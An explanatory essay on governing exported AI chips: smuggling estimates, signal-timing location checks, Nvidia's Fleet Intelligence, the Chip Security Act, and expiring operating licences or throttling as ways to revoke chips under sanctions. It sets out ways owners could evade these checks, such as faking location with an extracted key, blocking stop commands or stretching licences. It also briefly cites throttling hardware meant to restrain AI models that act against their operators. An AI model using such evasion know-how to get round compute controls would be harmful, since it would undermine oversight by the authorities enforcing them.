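# Using AI chip governance features to enforce sanctions and revoke chips after sale

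## Why chips sold abroad might be tracked, licensed or switched off

Post-sale revocation means ending or reducing the usefulness of an AI chip that a buyer acquired lawfully and still holds. Governments have long been able to refuse a sale, but revocation would let them act on chips already running in a data centre abroad, perhaps years after the buyer paid for them. The idea is a by-product of efforts to stop smuggling. Researchers and legislators have proposed that advanced chips should report their location or need a permission that expires, so that a smuggled chip would be easy to trace or useless to its new owner. A government could also use those tools against a customer it had once approved.

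An AI chip is a data-centre processor that companies use to train and run large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images. GPUs suit neural networks because they perform many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the best-known ones. Analysts measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100 and the company's newer B200 counts for about two and a half.

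Nvidia's largest rivals are American as well. Broadcom, which makes the TPU chip with Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent in computing power to 2 million Nvidia H100s, according to the research group Epoch AI. China is the main country trying to do without American designs, and Epoch AI describes two handicaps it faces in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. US controls on chipmaking equipment make it expensive for Chinese factories to produce chips in the huge numbers that AI needs, and the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented compared with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that only two of 22 notable AI models developed wholly in China by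 early 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. A US decision about a few companies' chips therefore affects nearly everyone who wants to build advanced AI, and those it excludes have a strong reason to get the chips some other way.

### Export controls, sanctions and diversion

An export control is a rule on which goods, software and technology may go to which countries, users and uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the US system. The department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Performance thresholds determine which chips the rules cover.

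The rules have changed often since then. Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, to fit under the thresholds. The department imposed a licence requirement on it in April 2025 but relented in July. In December 2025 the government began to allow sales of the stronger H200, though Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 have entered mainland China since. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that in November 2026 BIS began to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees an unusually high risk of diversion.

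Sanctions are legal bans on dealing with a named person, company, sector or country, imposed by a government for foreign policy or security reasons. Export controls depend mainly on the product and its destination, whereas sanctions depend on the party involved and can cover payments and services as well as goods. The two overlap because BIS also places special export restrictions on companies it names on its Entity List, to which it added the Chinese firm Huawei in 2019.

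Diversion means moving a chip to a place or user for which its sale was not authorised. Smuggling to China is the main example. A Chinese company that rents chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre and uses them over the internet is not diverting them, because the chips do not move. Grunewald describes this practice as generally legal so long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The BIS rules of November 2026 are an attempt to restrict this kind of remote access.

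### Control after delivery

Most export control happens before a chip leaves the seller. The exporter checks the customer and applies for a licence if the rules require one, and officials can refuse. After delivery, the legal restrictions still apply, but very little enforces them. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the rules are written as if someone can verify the end user after the sale and detect onward shipment through third countries, but they provide no way to do either.

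Enforcement after sale relies mostly on inspections and investigations. Nvidia sends people to customers' sites to check that products are still where they should be, but smugglers have learned to prepare for these visits. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee cites a December 2024 press investigation into smugglers who, when they heard an inspection was coming, copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and stuck them on other machines.

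The case that has drawn the most attention is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them, according to Grunewald. Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all the rest, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. But Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, and two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Even if every chip is where it should be, Nvidia needed repeated visits to check one customer, and people still disputed the result a year later.

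The US Bureau of Industry and Security has few resources to enforce export controls itself. The Center for a New American Security put the bureau's annual budget for this work at about $55 million, and the likely profits from just three reported smuggling operations at about $140 million.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Most discussions cite an estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024. This is the median result of a model in a June 2025 CNAS report, not a count of known cases, and the estimates range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes many times with different plausible inputs. On one route, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and re-export them. On the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk from server makers and pass on part of the order. CNAS also searched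 three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock that sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends to the end of 2025. The table gives its medians, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
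| 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Total to end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Smuggled computing power rose faster than the number of smuggled chips because smugglers switched to newer models such as the B200. The median estimate of the total would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

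Epoch AI calculated its headline figure as a weighted blend of two estimates. For the first, it added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists have alleged (almost 300,000 H100-equivalents), discounted the total for claims that may be false, and scaled up the result by assuming that roughly a quarter of diversion comes to light. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each is likely to handle. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively.

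The agreement is somewhat less reassuring than it looks. Two cases, Megaspeed and a set of charges involving the server maker Supermicro, make up about nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. If Nvidia is right that it has found Megaspeed's chips, that side of the estimate loses well over a third of its data, although the model allows for this. The grey-market side takes several inputs from CNAS, so the older and newer estimates are not independent.

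Other evidence also suggests that the total is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets this gap as a likely sign of smuggling. Grunewald also cites a report, based on two unnamed people, that a single group of shipments took about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. It is unclear how many of those chips belong to cases already counted. I think an estimate of several hundred thousand chips by the end of 2025 is well supported, but any more exact figure is a guess.

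Nvidia has dismissed smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", as Tom's Hardware reports in *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is defensible as a description of world supply, since Epoch AI's median estimate puts smuggled chips at about 3 percent of global AI computing power. But export controls exist to limit China's share of that power, and smuggled chips make up a much larger part of China's share. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that the trade exists. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

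### The proposed features

If nobody knows where a chip goes after delivery, an obvious remedy is to make it traceable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, which states learned to account for because it was the scarce input to nuclear weapons, and recommends adding geolocation through chips' firmware. CNAS proposed that BIS require owners outside the United States, as a condition of import, to prove periodically that their chips are not in China. Other proposals go beyond tracing and would let someone limit what a chip can do.

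Location verification means checking where a chip is, through inspection, the owner's statement or the timing of network signals. To use timing, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. The delay gives a maximum distance between the server and the chip.

An operating licence is a signed digital permission that expires unless someone renews it, and a chip needs a current one to run at full speed. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of small circuits across the chip track a usage allowance that shrinks with each authorised computation.

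Remote disablement means stopping or slowing a chip from a distance, either by sending it a stop command or by not renewing its operating licence.

In December 2026 only location verification is in use, and it runs in software. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require neoclouds outside the United States (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) to use its checking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is probably less than 1 percent of the world's AI computing power, since Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the stock has grown since. Nvidia told reporters that the tool has no remote shutdown function (林 2026, *輝達防走私新武器 10萬顆GPU可驗位置*). In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also says that its chips contain no remote off-switch. Congress may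 ask for more. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require tracking and leaves room for remote kill switches, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*.

### Diversion, sanctions and realignment

Suppose a cloud company in a third country buys 10,000 chips under a US licence to use them there. Three events might later lead the US government to want the chips switched off.

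In the diversion case, the company ships the chips to China, or sells them to someone who does. In the sanctions case, the chips stay where they are and the company keeps to the terms of the sale, but the US government later sanctions it, perhaps for its dealings with a foreign army. In the realignment case, the company has done nothing new, but its country has moved away from the US, for instance by signing a defence pact with a US rival. The US government may or may not have responded with sanctions.

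Switching off a diverted chip enforces the terms of the original sale. The buyer accepted limits on where the chip would run and who would use it, knew those limits when agreeing to the price, and could have kept the chip working by following them. Switching it off can still hurt an innocent party, such as a later purchaser who knew nothing of the chip's history, but that person's complaint is mainly against the seller who broke the terms.

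Someone who bought a chip expecting it to work as long as the hardware lasted can, if chips are revoked to enforce sanctions, use it only while a foreign government approves of them. A sanctioned company has some influence over the outcome, since governments often impose sanctions in response to conduct and sometimes lift them when the conduct stops. An owner whose country has changed alliances has much less influence. For example, a hospital group or university could lose its computing over a treaty it had no part in and perhaps opposed.

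Buyers of American technology already know that the rules can change, and a defender of revocation might argue that they have therefore accepted the political risk. So far, though, they have mainly risked losing future supplies, repairs and software updates. Having a working machine shut off on command would be a larger loss. The supplier could write revocation into the contract from the start, so that shutting down a sanctioned owner's chips would enforce the terms as signed, but a careful buyer would want a lower price for accepting the added term.

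Current practice is far from this, as the H20 shows. Before the licence requirement of April 2025, China had lawfully imported almost $18 billion worth of these chips, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, by Epoch AI's count. The requirement blocked further shipments but did not affect the H20s already in Chinese data centres, whose owners kept using them.

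## Location verification and what it gives a sanctioning government

To switch off a sanctioned company's chips, a government would first need to know which chips the company holds and where they are. Sales records show who bought a chip and where the seller shipped it, but they go out of date when the owner moves or resells the chip. Location verification would keep the record of the chip's location current. However, its designers intended it for catching smugglers, which takes less information than finding every chip a sanctioned company owns.

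### How signal timing limits a chip's position

Signal timing works because no message can outrun light. A check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have guessed in advance.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The landmark records when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the maker's records, which shows that the reply came from that particular chip.
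4. The landmark subtracts the time the chip needed to sign and converts the rest into a distance.

The conversion is

d ≤ v × (RTT − processing time) / 2

where d is the distance from the landmark, RTT is the round-trip time and v is the speed of the signal, about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre. The division by two is there because the signal travels both ways.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 3.5 milliseconds, of which the chip spent 0.5 on signing. In the remaining 3 milliseconds, a signal moving through fibre at 200,000 km per second can cover 600 km there and back, so the chip is at most 300 km away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds.

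The test gives only an upper limit on a chip's distance from a landmark, because indirect cable routes and network queues make the chip look farther away than it is. A quick reply can therefore rule out China, but a slow one does not show that the chip is there. Operators can lower the limit by repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply. They can also narrow the possible area by using several landmarks, since the chip must lie within the distance limit for each one.

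Each millisecond of error in the processing time changes the distance limit by 100 km. If the landmark allows for more processing time than the chip needs, a dishonest owner can use the extra time to make the chip seem closer than it is, so a careful operator subtracts only the shortest time in which the chip could sign. Radio and laser links also affect the limit because they carry signals at close to the full speed of light, which would raise it in the Singapore example from 300 km to about 450 km.

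Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a Tech Times report summarised in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). By the formula, that distance corresponds to a round trip of about a third of a millisecond. An operator would probably need a landmark in or near the same city and an almost direct cable to the chip to achieve this accuracy. According to the same report, a well-resourced adversary could fake a chip's location. One way would be to extract the chip's secret key and put it in another machine near the landmark.

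This accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from China, which is most of what an anti-smuggling officer wants to know, but enforcing sanctions requires more detail. A 300 km circle around Singapore includes southern Malaysia and part of Sumatra, so a single reading cannot establish which country the chip is in. Timing alone also cannot distinguish between two cloud companies in the same business park, even if only one is under sanctions. The signature identifies the chip, but someone still has to keep a list that links each chip to its owner.

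### When a chip does not reply

A chip that fails to reply to a location check may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, switched off for maintenance, still in its box, behind a firewall that blocks the challenge, or in a sensitive machine that its owner keeps off the internet. A missing reply is therefore not evidence of where the chip is or who has it.

Patterns across many chips are more informative than a single chip's missed check. Suppose ordinary faults keep 1 percent of a 10,000-chip data centre offline on a typical day. About 100 chips will miss their checks for innocent reasons, and an owner who had secretly sold 50 could hide the loss among them for a while. If 2,000 chips stopped replying in the same week and did not resume for a month, an inspector would have good reason to visit.

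### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The location tool now in use began as a maintenance aid. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service for spotting overheating, failing parts and idle processors. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia's launch post for the finished product, Fleet Intelligence, the agent collects data on power use, temperature, utilisation, errors and network links, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Customers then see their chips on a dashboard, grouped by site. Nvidia has published the agent's code, and the agent can read a server's settings but not change them.

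On Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the tool also performs attestation, a cryptographic proof of a chip's identity and the state of its firmware. The chip measures its firmware and signs the result with a key that traces back to Nvidia. Daily or on demand, an Nvidia server compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Attestation does not work on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Those chips can still send data, but an owner could more easily fake that data without the signed proof.

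It is less clear how the tool locates a chip. Nvidia's launch post describes customers enrolling servers by physical or cloud site and does not mention signal timing. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses communications latency, which would mean some form of timing. The difference matters because a customer could enrol a server under a false address but could not make a distant chip reply as quickly as a nearby one.

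Nvidia has recently made the tool much less optional. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia must enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Voltgrid News interprets the wider rule of 30 November, which covers all neoclouds outside the United States, as a condition of buying, but Nvidia has not given a start date, a list of chips or a penalty for companies that refuse. The closest thing to a known penalty is losing partner status. Some of Nvidia's partners see a possible benefit. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which has its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approved for chips.

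The US government will see some of the data because the tool's records feed into BIS audits, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*. Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive any data outside those audits.

A sanctions office would get patchy coverage. The 100,000 or so GPUs on the system are a small fraction of the installed base, and the new rule applies only to companies that rent chips out, so it does not cover a foreign ministry, a state laboratory or a manufacturer that runs its own data centre. Nvidia also could not use the tool to switch off chips it found in China, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out.

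### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia could withdraw or weaken its requirement at any time, and its rivals don't have to adopt it. The Chip Security Act would legally require checks on exported chips. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate bill, which gave companies six months to implement location verification, according to MeriTalk. Republican Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version in May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties.

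The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Supporters presented it as a measure against smuggling. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast argued that a country exporting advanced chips needs to be confident that they will not reach the Chinese military.

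Since then the sponsors have tried to attach the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Huizenga had drafted an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) in August 2025, and he offered a new text in June 2026. In July, unnamed sources told reporters that the Senate's package of agreed changes would include the Act and two other chip bills (*Tech*, 2026, a news item republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks). Beijing denounced the US chip curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

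*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions of the defence bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October. The two chambers then had to agree on a final text, which was due in December. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of chip bills that committee members want in the final package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The set presumably includes the Chip Security Act. Scott's support improves the Act's chances but does not settle what the final version will contain, and the wording has changed a good deal since 2025.

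#### What the Act would require

Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the June text, gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre chips. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Commerce Secretary chooses. The listed methods are:

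- regular inspections or stock-takes at the approved site;
- regular statements from a US-headquartered company, or another body that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- signal timing with a trusted landmark server;
- other mechanisms that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that a chip has not been diverted.

The text calls the company statements "attestations", but these are not the cryptographic proofs that Fleet Intelligence collects.

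Commerce could accept any one of these methods, so the Act might add little to the site visits that Nvidia already makes. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, which could give a dishonest operator time to move evidence. Smugglers have already prepared for announced visits by relabelling other servers.

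The duty to report diversion has weakened over time. Huizenga's original *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required export licence holders to tell BIS promptly about credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The committee's March 2026 version would instead have required companies to tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. Under the June text, Commerce "may" include such a duty in its rule but does not have to.

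#### The later assessment and the kill-switch dispute

Location checks are only the first stage. Every version of the Act also requires Commerce to study whether chips should have further security mechanisms later, and critics have concentrated on this second stage. *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, highlights it, and press coverage in 2025 described the bill as leaving room for remote kill switches.

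The critics had a strong case against the original bill. It ordered Commerce to examine ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could include slowing or disabling them. Commerce would then have had to require any mechanism it found appropriate. The wording about functionality covered only those chips, but the study's wider purposes included "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the Secretary considered appropriate. An official could have used that phrase to justify a mechanism aimed at lawful owners who later came under sanctions, or whose country had changed sides.

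The sponsors responded quickly. By July 2025, a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) included a clause on kill switches and geofencing, which restricts a chip to working only in permitted places. The June 2026 text keeps the clause nearly verbatim and drops the two passages that gave critics the most reason to worry.

| Provision | Original bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
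|---|---|---|
| First checks | Location verification within 180 days | Any accepted method within one year |
| Reporting diversion | Commerce must require it | Commerce may require it |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year; must cover ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work | Within two years, then yearly for three years; no mention of changing how chips work |
| Adopting further mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
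| Remote disablement | Not required; study and adoption possible | Not required, but not banned |

Supporters can fairly say that the current text does not order a kill switch. The clause says that nothing in the Act may be construed to "direct" the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's capability, but it does not forbid the Secretary to require one. The second-stage study covers any method that Commerce considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use", and an official could argue that remote disablement is such a method.

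An opponent could reasonably reply that the listed methods all establish where chips are, that Commerce would have to study how any new mechanism affects performance and cybersecurity, and that Congress would have named kill switches as something it was not asking for. It is hard to know which argument would win, but a kill switch requirement would be easier to block under this text than under the original. The sponsors did not include a sentence forbidding the Secretary to require any form of remote disablement, which would have ended the dispute.

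Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and one of the Act's sponsors, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview. His plan supports the critics' broader prediction that Congress will treat location checks as a first step, but it is not evidence of a hidden power in the present Act, because the new bill would need a separate vote.

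#### Whether companies could comply

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Foster says that Nvidia's own representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

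Nvidia's later actions make Foster's account more believable. Less than three weeks after the interview, the company announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use a tool that it says can verify the location and identity of chips. The Act also accepts inspections, which require no new technology. Some form of compliance therefore seems feasible. The industry's doubts are more reasonable if they concern a demanding version, with signal timing for every exported chip and protection against a capable state trying to fake the results. Hopper chips would be a particular problem because Fleet Intelligence cannot attest them.

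### From tracing smugglers to targeting owners

The June text of the Act would allow Commerce to keep a record of exported chips, with the location and current end-user of each. This is the part of the Act most useful for sanctions, but it has received much less attention than the kill-switch clause. The original bill contained the same power, but would have let Commerce demand the necessary information only from companies with an export licence. The June text extends this to anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export, so Commerce could question a data-centre landlord as well as the chip's owner. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because data collected to catch smugglers might later also help to verify an international treaty.

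A chip register would also help a government enforce sanctions. If a cloud company with 10,000 chips kept to the terms of its purchase but later came under US sanctions, signal timing would show nothing unusual, because the chips would still be where they should be. With a register, officials could look up the company's name and find out how many chips it has, which models they are and which buildings they are in. They could then estimate how much computing power the company would lose if its chips stopped working, identify the landlords and repair firms that keep the machines running, and watch for attempts to move the chips to a friendly company before the sanctions take effect.

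If the company's country changed sides, officials could sort the same register by location instead of owner. The June text would let Commerce require different mechanisms for different regions and parties, taking US foreign policy objectives into account, so Commerce could prepare by demanding closer tracking of chips bound for a country whose loyalty it doubted. The text would also let the Secretary declare such a country a destination of concern. That would affect chips arriving later from elsewhere, but chips already there would not count as diverted, since their owners had imported them lawfully.

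Neither provision mentions sanctions, and the text does not require Commerce to share its register with the Treasury, which administers most US financial sanctions. Using the register to enforce sanctions would therefore require some decisions within the government, but no new equipment in the data centre.

The register would be weakest at showing who benefits from a chip, which is what sanctions officials care about most. A sanctioned firm that rents computing from a neocloud may not appear if the record names the neocloud as the end-user. If a sanctioned investor secretly buys a stake in the neocloud, the chips will keep sending the same signed replies from the same building. Officials would still have to learn about such changes from company records, customer checks and intelligence.

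Even a perfect register would not stop a chip from working, and keeping it current depends on owners who have something to lose by refusing to cooperate. A neocloud that wants next year's chips has good reason to keep the agent installed and let the landmark's challenges through. Once sanctions cut off its future supply, that reason largely disappears, and the company can uninstall the agent, block the challenges and keep computing. Officials would still have the last record from before the sanctions, which might stay accurate for months because a large data centre is hard to move. They could use it to pressure the people and companies around the chips, but to stop the chips themselves they would need a mechanism that the owner could not easily disconnect.

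## Operating licences and remote disablement

A government that wants to disable a sanctioned company's chips can send them a command, or it can have chipmakers build them to stop working unless the owner keeps renewing a licence. The company could block a command because it runs the network the command would have to cross.

### Stop commands and expiring licences

A stop command would travel over the internet to the data centre, pass through the owner's firewall and reach the chip, which would check the signature and shut down. An owner who expects the command can block it or disconnect the site, since a data centre can train models without an outside connection. The signature prevents outsiders from forging a command but does not ensure that a genuine one arrives. Smuggled chips are even harder to reach because, as Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, there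 is no reliable way to send an off signal to chips in unknown places that are shielded and offline.

A chip with an expiring licence switches off when the licence runs out, without having to receive a message. The authority that issues renewals can cut off an owner by withholding the next one. Disconnecting the chip from the network does not help the owner, because it also blocks renewals.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can enforce rules on how the chip works. It argues that a time-limited licence is "the only reliable way to implement any kind of remote 'off switch'", because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the device.

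A command that gets through could stop a chip within seconds, whereas a licence has to run out first. A government could use both, with commands for chips that are still connected and expiry for the rest, but the command channel would add a danger for every buyer. A hacker who learned to forge commands could stop thousands of chips at once, while blocking renewals would leave owners some time to fix the problem before their licences ran out.

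### How an operating licence works

The term "operating licence" comes from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which likened the idea to the product keys that unlock paid software. The idea was aimed at owners who had obtained a chip in breach of an export agreement or refused a legally required check. Intel already sells something similar through Intel On Demand, a scheme in which customers buy licences to unlock extra functions on a chip they own. But an export-control licence has to withstand people who might spend millions to break it, which few Intel On Demand customers would do.

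Petrie (2024) set out a simple version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. It runs in firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip, and works as follows:

1. The owner reads each chip's identity number, which should be very hard to change, and sends it to the licensing authority.
2. The authority checks whether this owner may use this chip. If so, it writes a small file containing the chip's identity number, a serial number and an allowance of work, and signs the file with a secret key.
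3. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key in its firmware. It also checks that the identity number is its own and that the serial number is higher than any it has accepted before. An owner therefore cannot copy one licence to many chips or use it twice.
4. The chip records the serial number in protected memory and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works.
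6. When the meter reaches zero, the chip looks for another unused licence in its memory. If it finds none, it stops computing until the owner supplies one.

Operating licences do not require the chip to have an internet connection. The owner of an isolated machine could collect the identity numbers by hand, email them to the authority and carry the licences back on a memory stick. Licences can therefore cover isolated machines, where location checks by signal timing cannot work.

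Ansari describes a design from the research organisation RAND that cuts an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal performance instead of stopping it completely. A fleet of 10,000 chips would then have the computing power of about 100. That would probably be enough to copy data off the machines and request a licence renewal, but not to run a cloud business.

### How long a refused owner could keep computing

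An owner who loses the right to renew can still use up the current licence. If the licence allows a fixed number of operations, the time this takes is

T = B / r

where B is the remaining budget and r is the rate at which the chip works. Take a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is roughly what an H100 manages in training. A budget meant to last 90 days at that rate is

B = 4 × 10^14 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations

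since a day has 86,400 seconds.

Large owners would probably stagger their renewals evenly to spread out the work. When the authority stopped renewing licences, some chips would be close to expiry and others would have almost the full 90 days left. In a fleet of 10,000, about 111 chips would stop working each day, so half the fleet would have stopped by day 45 and all of it by day 90.

The company's chips would have 45 days of work left on average, enough for about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in total. As Ansari notes, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training passes 10^25 operations. The company might not be able to train such a model from scratch, because large training runs need many chips working together and the number still working would fall every day, but it could finish a run that was already well advanced.

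The owner could also run the chips more slowly. At a quarter of the normal rate, a 90-day budget lasts 360 days, and half the staggered fleet would still be running after 180. This would help a company that can get by on a small, steady service, such as fraud checks at a bank, while it looks for other suppliers or waits for the sanctions to end. The total amount of work stays the same, so it would not help a company that wants to train a large model quickly.

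Shorter licences would reduce how much computing a fleet could still do before they expired. With seven-day licences, half of the same fleet would stop working in three and a half days, and the fleet could do only about 1.2 × 10^24 more operations. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work), which would last an H100 about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

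Existing chips may not have enough protected memory for frequent licence renewals. The safest place to record used licences is a set of fuses that the chip can blow but nobody can restore, and Petrie guesses that a current chip might have only tens or hundreds available. If each licence uses one fuse, 20 fuses would cover five years of 90-day licences, and 100 would allow a renewal about every 18 days. Daily licences over five years would need about 1,800. Alternatively, the chip can issue a fresh random number with every request and accept only a licence that matches it. This needs no permanent record, but it makes restarting the chip harder.

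### Time limits, compute limits and throttling

A licence's allowance can be defined as a number of operations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists other measures, including elapsed time, energy use and the amount of data moved to and from memory. The choice of measure determines how an owner can make a licence last longer.

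A time limit gives officials a definite end date, however slowly the owner runs the chips. But the chip then needs a clock that the owner cannot set back and that keeps running, or resets safely, when the power is off. Clock cycles are easier to measure, and Petrie chose them because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow how long the chip has been in use. An owner could not save cycles by turning the chip off between jobs, because Petrie's design discards the rest of a partly used licence at shutdown. The owner could still stretch the licence by running the chip at a lower clock speed. The most useful licence for revocation would probably end after 90 days or 3.1 × 10^21 operations, whichever came first, so that the owner could not stretch it to 360 days.

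The penalty for expiry can vary too. Ma and Forzani (2026) show in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* that a chip could slow AI work by degrees. They simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU, and chose four controls that restrict parts of its memory system while the chip is running. Three affect the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares, by reducing its size, delaying its replies or limiting how much it can send. The fourth limits access to the smaller memories inside each group of processors.

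Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed the stage in which a language model reads a prompt by about 80 percent but hardly affected the stage in which it writes the answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond mainly slowed the writing stage. The controls would need fewer than about 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells, a negligible addition to a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Performance settled at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

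Ma and Forzani designed the controls to restrain AI models that might act against their operators' wishes, not to enforce sanctions. A government could still use them to apply pressure in stages, for instance by halving a company's computing power and threatening to cut it further. An 80 percent cut is much milder than RAND's fallback, since 10,000 chips would still do the work of 2,000. Ma and Forzani acknowledge that people might block a trigger that comes from outside the chip. To make revocation work, chips would therefore have to run slowly by default and return to full speed only with a valid licence.

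### Licences tied to a place

A location-bound licence lets a chip run at full speed only if it can show that it is in a permitted location. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, recommends that governments consider requiring such licences for new chips. In the version Petrie and colleagues describe, the chip contacts a landmark server and uses the reply time to establish that it is close enough. If it gets no suitable reply, it enters a restricted mode.

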